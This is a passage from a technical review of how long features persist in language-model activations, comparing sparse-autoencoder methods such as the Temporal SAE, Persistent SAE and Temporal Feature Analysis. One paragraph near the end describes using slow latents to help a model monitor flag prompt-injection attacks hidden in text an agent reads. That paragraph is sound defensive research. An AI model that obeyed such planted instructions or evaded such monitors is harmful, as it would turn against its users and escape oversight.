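Filtering shows what slow signals contain, but not how many units are slow. Chien, Zhang and Honey measured how long changing the beginning of a sentence affected each unit in an LSTM (*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, 2020). They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". They replaced the first part with 30 random passages from the same novel and compared each unit's activations over the unchanged second part. A unit's timescale was the number of words it took for the difference to fall by half.

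Of the 635 measurable units in the upper layer, about 70% had a timescale under 3 words and about 13% had one over 7 words. A character-level model had a similar distribution, with over 63% of units below 3 characters and fewer than 15% above 10. Repeating the word-level test on Wikipedia sentences gave timescales that correlated at 0.82 with the originals. But when the first part ended with a full stop, most units had a timescale near zero.

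These results suggest that few units have a long memory, but not necessarily that few are persistent. The original and replacement passages came from the same English translation of a Russian novel, so a unit that detects English or nineteenth-century fiction would have about the same activation after either one. The test would not measure how long such a unit stays active.

A good detector can also have long runs and a short memory. As the earlier log-odds calculation showed, an ideal French detector stays on through a French passage but turns off after only a few contrary tokens. If a researcher replaced earlier French text with English, the detector's activity would return to normal within a few words. By Chien and colleagues' definition, its timescale would be a few words, even if its runs lasted for hundreds.

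### Similarity between whole activations

Lubana and colleagues instead studied transformers, and looked at entire activation vectors rather than single units. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with text from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents. For two of their three measurements, they built a stationary surrogate, an altered version of the data whose statistics don't depend on position.

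They began with the number of dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took the vectors at the same position in many texts, scaled them to length 1, and calculated

dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine between vectors from different texts)

If the vectors are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/k and the formula gives k. In both models, the dimension rose steadily with position.

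To build the surrogate, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, in a different random order for each text. The vector at position 400 then comes from a random point in each text, and the dimension is nearly constant across positions. Because the surrogate consists of the same vectors as the original data, the choice of texts can't explain the rise in the original.

The rise in dimension is not evidence that features persist, though. The dimension would also rise if every token were independent of the others but vectors became more varied later in a text. A feature for French that is active from the first token to the last in 1% of documents would persist without making the dimension rise.

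The second measurement was autocorrelation, the cosine between the vectors at two tokens 5 to 20 tokens apart in the same text. It varied with position. Here the surrogate replaced each pair's similarity with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, which removes changes with position but keeps the average similarity at every distance, including any similarity due to persistence. The comparison therefore shows that the similarity of nearby tokens depends on their position. It does not test whether they are more alike than independent tokens would be. Distances of up to 20 tokens are also too short to identify features that last for hundreds.

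Both measurements are sensitive to the large mean that activations share. If the mean accounts for half of each vector's squared length, two unrelated tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, which could be mistaken for a strong correlation. The average squared cosine is then at least 0.25, so the dimension can't exceed 4, however many other directions vary. If the mean's share fell to 40% later in the text, this limit would rise to 6.25. Part of the measured increase in dimension could therefore come from the mean's shrinking share. Lubana and colleagues describe subtracting the mean only for their third measurement.

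Position causes a similar problem. Part of a model's activation can encode where the token is in the text. If this part changes slowly, it is similar for neighbouring tokens, even in a list of random words.

For the third measurement, Lubana and colleagues calculated how much of a token's vector can be rebuilt as a weighted sum of the vectors before it. With 500 preceding tokens, the sum accounted for up to 80% of the variance. They chose the weights with the current vector already known, so this figure doesn't measure how accurately the earlier vectors could predict it.

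Combining 500 vectors would produce some fit even if they were unrelated to the vector being fitted. Gemma 2 2B's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so if their variance were spread evenly across them, 500 unrelated vectors would explain about 22% of it. Real activations usually have most of their variance in fewer directions, which would raise the figure. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline for this measurement but don't explain how they calculated it. Using 500 tokens from another document would be a useful control.

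Even with that control, the measurement would not distinguish features that stay active from features that recur. A comma's vector resembles those of earlier commas, so much of it can be explained by the preceding text even if no feature stayed active in between.

### How long a latent's direction stays elevated

Luo and colleagues studied individual SAE latents. Let pⱼ be the projection of a token's activation onto the direction of latent j, meaning how far the vector points in that direction. They defined persistence at a lag of n tokens as

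Rⱼ(n) = (average pⱼ at n tokens after the latent is active − overall average pⱼ) / (average pⱼ where the latent is active − overall average pⱼ)

For example, suppose a French latent's projection averages 0.1 over all text, 10 at tokens where the latent is active, and 6 at positions 100 tokens later. Then Rⱼ(100) is (6 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.6, so about 60% of the rise above average remains. A value of 0 means the projection is back to average. Subtracting the overall average removes the effect of a constant mean.

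In the two-state chain, if the projection is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, Rⱼ(n) equals the correlation (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

Luo and colleagues trained ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They measured persistence at lags from 1 to 512 in Pile documents of up to 1,024 tokens. To avoid unreliable averages, they kept only latents that were active at least 256 times and had at least 64 usable activations at every lag.

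As a control, they joined sentences from different documents so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same one. Each sentence still made sense, but no subject continued from one to the next. They fitted the decline in median persistence with a power law, n⁻ᵝ. The exponent β was about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87–0.92 for the control. With β set to 0.9 for the control, the fitted curves imply the following persistence relative to lag 1.

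| Lag in tokens | Natural documents | Joined sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 29% |
| 16 | 41% | 8% |
| 64 | 26% | 2% |
| 512 | 14% | 0.4% |

This is better evidence of persistence than the similarity of whole activations, because the control removes the document's continuity and keeps most other things the same. Tokens in the control also have positions, so slowly changing position signals can't easily explain the gap. However, the control is incoherent, so the model may process its sentences differently.

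The slow decline is consistent with earlier findings that correlations in text follow a power law. But the fit describes the median of many latents, so it doesn't show that a typical latent decays as a power law. Latents that each decay exponentially at a different rate can together produce something close to a power law.

A document contributes at a given lag only if it is longer than that lag. At a lag of 512, the document must have more than 512 tokens and the latent must be active in the first 512, so the values at long and short lags come from somewhat different samples.

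### When the direction is elevated but the latent is off

In Gemma 2 2B, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that latents stayed active for an average of fewer than two tokens in a row, while Luo and colleagues found persistence above zero after 512 tokens. The two studies used different SAEs, but the results probably differ mainly because Luo and colleagues' persistence measure, Rⱼ, uses the projection at the later token whether or not the latent is active there.

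A persistence of 0.3 could therefore have several causes:

- **The latent turns back on.** It might be at full strength on 30% of the later tokens and absent from the rest, like a feature that responds to a recurring word.
- **The SAE misses a weak signal.** The direction might remain at 30% of its earlier strength throughout, below the latent's threshold. This is the pattern that spurious localization predicts.
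- **Another feature overlaps with it.** Suppose the direction for the word "les" overlaps with the French direction by 0.5. At "les", French at strength 10 contributes 5 to the projection and the word itself contributes 10. At other French tokens, only the 5 remains. The latent for "les" then has a persistence of about a third through the whole passage, although the word appeared at a single token.

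The threshold can also make persistence look too low. If the French signal averages 8 over a passage but 10 at the tokens where the latent is active, Rⱼ drops to about 0.8 at lag 1 and stays there. This drop occurs because the calculation starts from tokens where the signal is stronger than average, not because the property has weakened.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by applying the earlier check for gaps and measuring the projection only where the latent is off, after subtracting what the active latents contribute.

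Luo and colleagues' second test comes close to this, because it looks for traces of earlier latents in the SAE's reconstruction error. They took the latents active n tokens earlier, multiplied each by its own fitted weight, and added the result to the current reconstruction. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and tested them on another 100.

For Pythia-160M, latents from the previous token removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's error and 0.61% of the Matryoshka SAE's. At a lag of 32 tokens, they removed 0.22% and 0.13%. For Gemma 2 2B, both SAEs improved by about 0.40% at lag 1, but by only about 0.02% at lag 16. When Luo and colleagues instead took the earlier latents from the joined sentences and refitted the weights, the reconstruction became slightly worse.

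At lag 1, 76% to 91% of the weights were positive, so the SAEs usually left out some signal in the directions of latents that had just been active, as spurious localization predicts.

The amount recovered is small. The BatchTopK SAE for Pythia-160M leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.89% of the error recovers roughly 0.06% of the total variance. For Gemma 2 2B, where about 27% is unexplained, the method recovers roughly 0.1%. It probably underestimates what is missing because it adds the same fraction of a latent's earlier strength whether the latent is currently on or off. When the latent is already on, the addition may be unnecessary, which lowers the fitted weight.

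In a follow-up, Luo and colleagues let each earlier latent also add the directions of eight others. Choosing the eight with the closest directions helped more than choosing latents that tended to be active nearby, which did only slightly better than random latents whose directions overlapped equally. So the missing signal lies mostly along a latent's own direction, not across the other latents for the same topic.

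Frequency filtering also suggests that SAE codes reflect fast changes more than slow ones. Lubana and colleagues split Gemma 2 2B's activations on short stories into a slow part and a fast part with about equal energy. For each part, they measured how closely the similarities between tokens matched the similarities between those tokens' SAE codes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match for three standard kinds of SAE was 0.54 with the fast part and 0.35–0.37 with the slow part. The stories were no longer than about 100 tokens, so the slow part can't be used to tell a feature that lasts 100 tokens from one that lasts 500.

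### Does reconstruction get worse later in a text?

If a model's active features accumulate as it reads, an SAE with a fixed number of active latents should reconstruct later tokens less well. Early tests of SAEs on long texts seemed to show this. One SAE was trained on 128-token sequences of web text and judged by how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructed activations. It worked well up to about 200 tokens in layer 12, but only up to about its training length in layer 0.

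The difference between layers suggests another cause. Activations in layer 0 contain little or no information from earlier tokens, so an accumulation of contextual features can't easily explain the failure there. Unfamiliar position signals are a more likely explanation, because the SAE had never been trained on positions beyond 128.

A better test would stay within the training length, so that the model has been trained on every position, and compare natural documents with Luo and colleagues' joined sentences. If the error rises equally in both, the cause is probably position, but if it rises only in natural documents, the cause is probably the continuing context.

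The test should divide the error at each position by the variance of the activations at that position, because activations that vary more tend to have larger errors even if the SAE captures the same share of their variance. It should also track L0, the number of active latents, at each position, because a BatchTopK SAE can use more latents on later tokens, which could keep the error constant even as the number of features grows.

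## Dictionaries that reward or learn persistence in each feature

Standard SAEs leave out a little of the signal from latents that were active a few tokens earlier. One way to recover it is to train with a loss that rewards latents for staying on, as Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) did with the Temporal SAE in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. Another is to give each latent a memory, as Luo and colleagues did with the Persistent SAE. Both groups used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and a budget of 20 active latents per token.

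### A loss that compares neighbouring tokens

The Temporal SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with two groups of latents and one extra loss term. The first 20% of the latents form the inner group, which must reconstruct each activation on its own. These latents are called "high-level" and the rest "low-level".

The extra term applies only to the high-level latents. Each training batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens from many different texts. Let zᵢ be the high-level code (the list of latent strengths) at the later token of pair i, let yᵢ be the code at the earlier token, and let s be the cosine between two codes. The loss for pair i is

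−log( exp(s(zᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, yⱼ)) )

The contrastive loss is low when a token's code resembles the previous token's code and differs from the codes in other pairs. Training averages this loss over the batch and adds a symmetric term that starts from the earlier tokens.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs, one from French prose and one from Python code. If codes have a cosine similarity of 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts, the loss is 0.37 per pair. The loss rises to 0.69 if all the codes are identical, or if no two codes share an active latent.

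Penalising the squared difference between neighbouring codes would be simpler, but it would favour latents that are equally active in every text, because a code that never changes has no penalty. The need to reconstruct activations prevents a complete collapse but doesn't remove this incentive. The contrastive loss does remove it, because a latent that is always on also makes a token's code more similar to codes from other texts, which the loss penalises.

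The contrastive loss favors rare features. In a simplified version that Bhalla and colleagues derive, each pair is rewarded for its similarity minus the average similarity across the batch. A French latent active in 1% of texts therefore keeps about 99% of its reward, while an English latent active in 90% keeps only 10%.

Bhalla and colleagues tried the simpler penalty on Pythia-160M and tested it with probes that used five latents to classify tokens from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Compared with probes on the contrastive version, these were 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying the question's subject, 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from, and 1 point more accurate at identifying the token's part of speech.

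### How far the reward reaches

Comparing adjacent tokens does little to keep a latent active for hundreds of tokens. The table shows how often an active latent would also be active at an earlier token if all its runs had the same length and were far apart.

| Run length | Also active one token earlier | Also active at a random token 1–24 earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 50% | 2% |
| 10 tokens | 90% | 19% |
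| 100 tokens | 99% | 88% |
| 500 tokens | 99.8% | 98% |

Extending a feature's active run from 10 tokens to 500 barely changes how well adjacent tokens match, but it makes tokens farther apart match much better. Bhalla and colleagues tested a version that compares each token with a random one up to 24 tokens earlier. Accuracy rose by 11 points for identifying the question, but fell by 2 points for subject and 10 points for part of speech.

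The contrastive loss pulls together tokens from the same text and pushes apart tokens from different texts, even texts on the same subject, so it trains the latents to do something close to identifying the question. The subject results are therefore better evidence that the latents represent something general. The probes used only the last 20 tokens of each question, so they can't show whether any latent stays active for longer than that.

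### What the Temporal SAE learned

The extra loss reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. The Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance for Pythia-160M and 75% for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 95% and 76% for BatchTopK. It did not reduce absorption, a possible cause of gaps in a latent's activity. On a standard absorption test, where lower is better, it scored 0.24 and a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.22.

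The probes identified subjects and questions more accurately from the Temporal SAE than from standard SAEs, and lost little or no accuracy on part of speech. Most of the improvement came from the high-level latents.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active latents changed clearly where one text ended and the next began. Some latents kept firing in later, unrelated texts, and the researchers suggest this is because the model retains earlier context. The trained Temporal SAE encodes each token separately, so it can't cause this carry-over. But the latents could instead be responding to something the texts share, such as formal language.

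In a steering test with 30 latents, the Temporal SAE balanced introducing the intended concept and keeping the text coherent better than the baselines did. When the researchers strongly increased its latent for medical case reports, the model still wrote about cases, while the matching Matryoshka latent made it repeat strings of digits. However, each latent had to produce the concept in its own label, and more specific labels were harder to satisfy. The researchers acknowledge that this disadvantaged one baseline, a publicly available SAE with more specific labels.

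None of these tests measures how long the latents stay on. The closest evidence is a frequency analysis of Gemma 2 2B's latents, which divides the power in cycles shorter than four tokens by the power in longer ones. A latent whose activity was independent from token to token would score about 1, and one that stayed on for hundreds of tokens at a time would score close to 0. The high-level latents averaged 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the matching group in a Matryoshka SAE and 0.84 for BatchTopK.

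A second measure, the ratio of variation within eight-token blocks to variation between them, showed a larger effect. The ratio was 3.85 for the Temporal SAE's high-level latents and 7.94 for the Matryoshka SAE's, which implies that slow variation made up roughly 21% of the total in the Temporal SAE and 11% in the Matryoshka SAE. The contrastive loss therefore makes activity slower, but most of the variation in a typical high-level latent still happens within a few tokens.

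One reason may be that the model's representations are not smooth in the way the loss assumes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of on adjacent tokens. A memory could carry information across the gaps between those positions.

### A memory for each latent

At each token, a Persistent SAE first computes a sparse code in the same way as a BatchTopK SAE. Let aⱼ(t) be the strength of latent j in this code. The latent also has a state, which is updated by

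hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states rather than from the sparse code. The states start at zero in each text. Each latent has its own λ, between 0 and 0.999. Training adjusts λ only to improve reconstruction, so no latent has to be slow.

Suppose the sparse code contains French at strength 10 for 200 tokens and at zero before and after. The state then behaves as follows.

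| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| First French token | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10th French token | 9.99 | 0.96 |
| 69th French token | 10 | 5 |
| 200th French token | 10 | 8.7 |
| 10 tokens after the French ends | 0.01 | 7.8 |
| 69 tokens after the French ends | 0 | 4.3 |

A one-token lapse in the middle of the passage lowers the state by 1% when λ is 0.99 and by half when λ is 0.5. But the latent with λ at 0.99 takes 69 tokens to reach half strength, the same delay as in the earlier example of attention that averages over a wide window. It also can't reset when the language changes, a limitation Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

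This delay makes λ a poor measure of how long a property lasts. If the French component of the model's vectors is 10 throughout the passage and zero elsewhere, a λ of zero reconstructs it perfectly. With λ at 0.99, the squared error is about 43% of the component's total squared strength. A slow memory helps only if the sparse code is noisy or has gaps, so that averaging removes more error than the delay adds. A feature could last for 500 tokens and still have a λ near zero if the encoder detects it well at every token.

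### The learned timescales are short

Without new activity, a latent's state falls to 37% of its value after −1/ln λ tokens, so each learned λ can be converted into a timescale.

| | λ | Timescale in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, median latent | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 95th percentile | 0.445 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-12B, median latent | 0.338 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-12B, 95th percentile | 0.622 | 2.1 |
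| Gemma 2 2B, slowest example listed | 0.918 | 12 |

The example in the last row responds to cosmology and related science. Even its memory is far shorter than a typical passage on the subject, and most latents have almost no memory. Luo and colleagues label latents relative to one another, calling the top 1% by λ "slow" and the bottom 50% "fast".

The values of λ are stable across training setups. Five ways of initialising λ gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142 on Pythia-160M. Lengthening the training texts from 32 tokens to 512 raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. Across ten models, larger ones tended to have higher medians, possibly because they track context better. Other explanations remain possible, since the study used one layer of each model and the same number of latents throughout.

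Giving each latent its own λ also matters. When all the latents shared one λ, it settled at about 0.04, which is almost no memory. When they shared 100 values, the 95th percentile of λ was 0.18, less than half of what it was when every latent had its own.

The ranking of latents by λ is more informative than the values themselves. Latents with a higher λ had directions that stayed elevated for longer in the model's own vectors, by the persistence measure Rⱼ(n) described earlier. Rⱼ(n) doesn't use the states, so the agreement suggests that the learned ranking reflects real differences between latents.

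### Reconstruction with the same number of entries

The budget of 20 applies only to new activations. The state also contains what remains of earlier ones, so the decoder reads an average of about 476 nonzero entries per token for Pythia-160M and 560 for Gemma 2 2B. To check whether the Persistent SAE depends on having this many entries, Luo and colleagues kept only the largest ones at each token and measured the share of variance explained.

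| Largest entries kept | Pythia, BatchTopK | Pythia, Persistent | Gemma, BatchTopK | Gemma, Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.9% | 92.1% | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| 40 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| 80 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| All | 93.1% | 93.3% | 72.9% | 72.5% |

The hundreds of smaller entries therefore add almost nothing. Luo and colleagues conclude that the Persistent SAE reconstructs as well as standard SAEs under the same limit. That is roughly right for Pythia-160M, but for Gemma 2 2B the Persistent SAE reconstructs worse than BatchTopK at every limit. It also has slightly more new activations per token, about 22 or 23 compared with 19 or 20. However, cutting the code to 20 entries puts a decoder trained to use all of them at a disadvantage.

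Memory does not improve reconstruction much. This fits the earlier finding that activations from the previous token could recover only about 0.1% of the total variance. So the main argument for the Persistent SAE has to be that its slow latents represent something useful.

### What the slow latents represent

Luo and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict where the latent was active. On Pythia-160M, these predictions scored 0.93 for fast latents, 0.84 for slow ones and 0.91 for BatchTopK. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.89, 0.79 and 0.87, in the same order. Fast latents often respond to a fixed string, such as "U.S. Pat. No.", while some slow ones respond to narratives of ethnic discrimination or population studies of cancer.

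The test scored only new activations and left out the state, which may explain part of the gap. A latent that represents a topic can receive new activations at only a few tokens in the passage, and a description of the topic wouldn't be enough to identify which ones. The slow latents' new activations fall disproportionately on punctuation, where models may gather information about the preceding text. If a latent fires at commas 12 tokens apart and has a λ of 0.9, its state falls to 28% of its peak by the next comma. The state would therefore record the topic continuously, though unevenly, even with scattered new activations.

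To test whether the states track topics, Luo and colleagues joined equal-length segments of MMLU questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the subject at each token. They also averaged the code of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE over time, using the same formula with either a fixed λ or λ values learned after the SAE was trained. The scores below are for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

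| Code | Order of adding latents | 1% of latents | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Random | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, λ learned afterwards, decoder refitted | Slowest first | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The Persistent SAE was trained without subject labels, yet the slowest 1% of its latents (164) contain nearly as much information about the subject as the whole dictionary. Learning λ after the encoder was trained did not have this effect, so the encoder and the timescales need to be learned together.

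But the best score in the table, 0.91, came from averaging an ordinary SAE's code. Decoding that average explains only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder, but this matters little to someone who wants only the topic and can keep the original code for everything else. The comparison at 1% also favours the Persistent SAE, because only its latents and those with λ learned afterwards are ranked. A fairer test would rank the BatchTopK latents by their measured persistence before averaging them.

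Luo and colleagues also applied the slow latents to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in text it reads. They had Gemma 2 2B act as a monitor and read records of failed attacks, where the agent didn't do what the attacker wanted. At the end of the untrusted text, a probe trained at that position was 94–97% accurate using the standard SAEs or the Persistent SAE's new activations. Up to 350 tokens later, accuracy with those codes had fallen towards chance, while the slow latents remained informative. Adding the slow latents' directions to the monitor's vectors also had the largest effect on whether it flagged the record.

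The slow latents' memory probably doesn't explain this by itself. With a λ of 0.92, only about 1% of a state remains after 50 tokens. Unless a few latents are much slower than that, the monitor's later vectors must still contain information about the attack. This could happen if the agent's later text also differs, for instance by commenting on the suspicious instructions. For practical monitoring, an obvious baseline is to store the first alarm, which needs no slow latents.

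### Why the two papers disagree about smoothness

Both papers measure how abruptly latents change. For each latent active in a text, the smoothness score is the largest value of

|fⱼ(t) − fⱼ(t − 1)| / ‖x(t) − x(t − 1)‖

where f is the latent's strength and x is the model's vector. The score is then averaged over latents and texts, and lower means smoother. Bhalla and colleagues reported that the Temporal SAE's high-level latents were smoother than its low-level ones on Pythia-160M. When Luo and colleagues retrained it, the order was reversed.

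| Pythia-160M | Original, high-level | Original, low-level | Retrained, high-level | Retrained, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The Matryoshka results explain much of the conflict. In both papers, the Temporal SAE's high-level score is about a quarter lower than that of a Matryoshka SAE trained by the same researchers, so the papers agree on the effect of the contrastive loss. But in the second paper, the high-level group was much less smooth even without that loss.

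The two dictionaries also seem to differ in what share of their active latents are high-level. The Temporal SAE's score for all latents was 0.12 in the first paper and 0.13 in the second. Since this score is roughly an average of the two groups' scores, high-level latents made up about 60% of those active in a text in the first paper and about 30% in the second. If fewer latents have to reconstruct the whole activation, each probably has to be stronger, which makes its jumps larger.

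The reason the division differs is less clear. Luo and colleagues gave the high-level reconstruction a weight of 0.2 and the full reconstruction 0.8, while the formula in the original paper weights them equally. But their Matryoshka SAE used equal weights and had an even larger gap between the groups, so the weights can't be the whole explanation. The length of the test texts could also matter, because a latent has more chances to make a large jump in a longer text. On Gemma 2 2B, an earlier version of the second paper found the same order as the original, with 0.12 for high-level latents and 0.16 for low-level ones.

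The score does not measure persistence. A French latent that turns on at strength 10 and stays on for 200 tokens can have the same score as a comma latent that reaches 10 at a single token. The contrastive loss doesn't directly target the score, because it uses cosines, which stay the same if every latent becomes ten times stronger. This may help explain an odd result in the first paper. Replacing the contrastive loss with the plain penalty on changes raised the high-level score from 0.09 to 0.16, while the Matryoshka SAE, which has no temporal loss, scored 0.12.

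The score is even less informative for the Persistent SAE, because the update formula multiplies each new activation by 1 − λ. On Pythia-160M, the slow latents' states scored 0.05, but their new activations scored 0.21, worse than the 0.13–0.15 of the other SAEs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the states are smooth partly by construction.

### Whether the persistence is in the model

The Temporal SAE more plausibly finds persistence that already exists. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes that it still learns to reproduce individual token states. If one of its latents stays on for 50 tokens, something in each of the 50 vectors must activate it.

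Training still influences which properties the latents represent, but those properties need not be topics. A signal for the token's position would also satisfy the contrastive loss, because neighbouring tokens have similar positions and tokens from other texts usually don't. Training a Temporal SAE on sentences joined from different documents would help to test this. If its high-level latents changed just as slowly, the topic of the text could not explain their slowness.

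*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the correlation between neighbouring video frames. It was 0.435 in an image model's activations, 0.277 in a standard SAE's latents, and 0.299 in the latents when a contrastive loss was added. The loss recovered only about a seventh of the correlation that the standard SAE had lost, so in this case it did not make the latents more persistent than the model's activations.

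The Persistent SAE itself adds persistence, since a state would fade gradually even if the model's vectors changed completely at the next token. In a text joined from sentences on four subjects, the cosine between two tokens' slow states was on average 0.57 higher when the tokens came from the same sentence than when they came from different ones. For the same latents' new activations, the difference was only 0.03. Averaging makes the states of neighbouring tokens more alike whatever the latents represent, so it could account for most of the 0.57.

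This objection applies less to another experiment by Luo and colleagues. For each latent, they found eight partners that tended to fire within 16 tokens of it in other documents. They then followed a segment of text with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The difference was smaller for the original latent and absent for randomly chosen latents with similar activity and λ. A subject can therefore persist through a group of latents that fire at different times, even if no single latent stays active.

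## Dictionaries that separate or pool what a passage has in common

The Temporal SAE and the Persistent SAE describe each token with one set of latents and are designed to keep some of those latents active for longer. Other methods change what the dictionary encodes. Before encoding a token, Temporal Feature Analysis removes the part that the earlier text predicts. Turn-averaged SAEs encode the average of a whole passage, and temporal crosscoders encode several neighbouring tokens together.

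### Predicting from context and encoding the rest

Lubana and colleagues proposed Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) after arguing that standard SAEs wrongly treat tokens as independent. They renamed it "Temporal SAE" in the conference version, but its design differs from that of Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE.

TFA rebuilds each vector xₜ as D(pₜ + nₜ), where D is the dictionary, pₜ is the predicted code and nₜ is the novel code:

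1. An attention layer compares xₜ with the vectors of all earlier tokens. It combines the earlier vectors into pₜ, giving the most weight to those that match best.
2. TFA subtracts the predicted part, Dpₜ, from xₜ.
3. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder describes what is left, so nₜ = TopK(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ)).

Training minimises

Σₜ (‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ))

The sparsity penalty R applies only to the novel code, so the predicted code can have any number of active entries. A property that lasts for 200 tokens should need an active entry in the novel code only when it first appears. This is close to recording only changes, except that TFA computes the unchanged part from earlier vectors instead of storing it.

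The word "predicted" is slightly misleading, because the current vector helps determine which earlier tokens the attention layer uses. At a comma, for example, the layer can attend to earlier commas. The predicted code can therefore contain features that recur as well as features that stay active.

On Gemma 2 2B, TFA explained 73–79% of the variance in stories, web text and code, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE (72–79%). An attention layer trained without the novel code explained only 29–40%. The two parts of the full model contribute very different amounts, as seen in these figures for web text.

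| | Predicted part | Novel part | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's length | 80.5% | 19.5% | |
| Variance explained | 17% | 66% | 79% |

Lubana and colleagues note that the 80% is consistent with their earlier finding that context accounts for up to 80% of an activation's variance. But they subtracted the mean activation before measuring that variance, while the length of the predicted part includes the mean. Their error figures imply that the mean makes up between a third and a half of the activations' squared length. Using the mean alone would then leave an error of roughly 0.5 to 0.65 of the squared length, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for the predicted part alone. Much of the predicted part's 80% is therefore probably shared by all texts rather than specific to the passage.

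### What the predicted part tracks

The rest of the predicted part does seem to change slowly. In the earlier comparison of slow and fast activity, the predicted code's similarity to the slow part was 0.75, compared with 0.35–0.37 for standard SAEs. Its similarity to the fast part was 0.18. The novel code showed the opposite pattern, with 0.19 for slow and 0.75 for fast.

Lubana and colleagues then tested whether the predicted code follows events in a story. They had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and mark where each event began. They subtracted the mean code and compared the codes of pairs of tokens. Predicted codes were much more alike within an event than across events. Novel codes and standard SAE codes were rarely alike in either case, and a clustering algorithm grouped SAE codes mainly by word.

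Any average over earlier tokens makes neighbouring tokens more alike, so a test of similarity within events needs a running average of an ordinary SAE's code as a control. In Luo and colleagues' test, such an average identified a passage's subject better than the Persistent SAE did. However, TFA's attention weights formed blocks that seemed to match parts of the story, which a running average can't do. The sharpness of the boundaries is therefore better evidence than the similarity within events.

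On the four-subject text described earlier, Luo and colleagues found that the Persistent SAE's slow states separated the subjects more clearly than TFA's predicted code did. One text isn't enough to show which method is better.

Another test used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "old man" looks like a noun phrase, but "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They measured how similar the codes for the subject, verb and object were to one another. For the predicted code, these similarities were nearly the same in both versions, but they differed a lot for the novel code and for standard SAEs.

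Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predicted code captures the correct structure. But a code that blurs neighbouring words together would also hardly change when "old" becomes "sailors". The model reads from left to right, so at "man" it has not yet seen the words that resolve the ambiguity. The sentences are also only 20–40 tokens long, so the test is more relevant to grammar than to persistent features.

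A test on chat transcripts is more relevant here because the speaker stays the same for a whole turn. Lubana and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the codes for the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations. Only the predicted code clearly separated the user's text from the assistant's.

They also tested whether the predicted code affects what the model writes. They gave the model a long list of everyday words, in which each word was next to the previous one on a hidden map, and the model learned the map from the list. When they used the predicted code to replace the last token's representation with another word's, the model's next-word predictions changed as the map required for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed this.

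### The price of a dense code

TFA keeps its novel code sparse, but not the part that should contain persistent features. Luo and colleagues trained TFA with 16,384 latents and a budget of 20 for the novel code. TFA's full code averaged about 2,660 active entries per token on Pythia-160M and 3,680 on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the variance explained when the decoder uses only the largest entries, as in their test of the Persistent SAE.

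| Largest entries kept | Pythia, BatchTopK | Pythia, TFA | Gemma, BatchTopK | Gemma, TFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.9% | 23.8% | 71.7% | 29.4% |
| 320 | 93.1% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 36.9% |
| All | 93.1% | 91.3% | 72.9% | 62.3% |

A standard SAE stores the mean activation in its bias, which uses no latents. The equations of Lubana and colleagues have no bias, so TFA may need many of its entries just to rebuild the mean, which may explain part of the collapse. Even so, 2,660 entries per token are too many for researchers to read the way they read 20.

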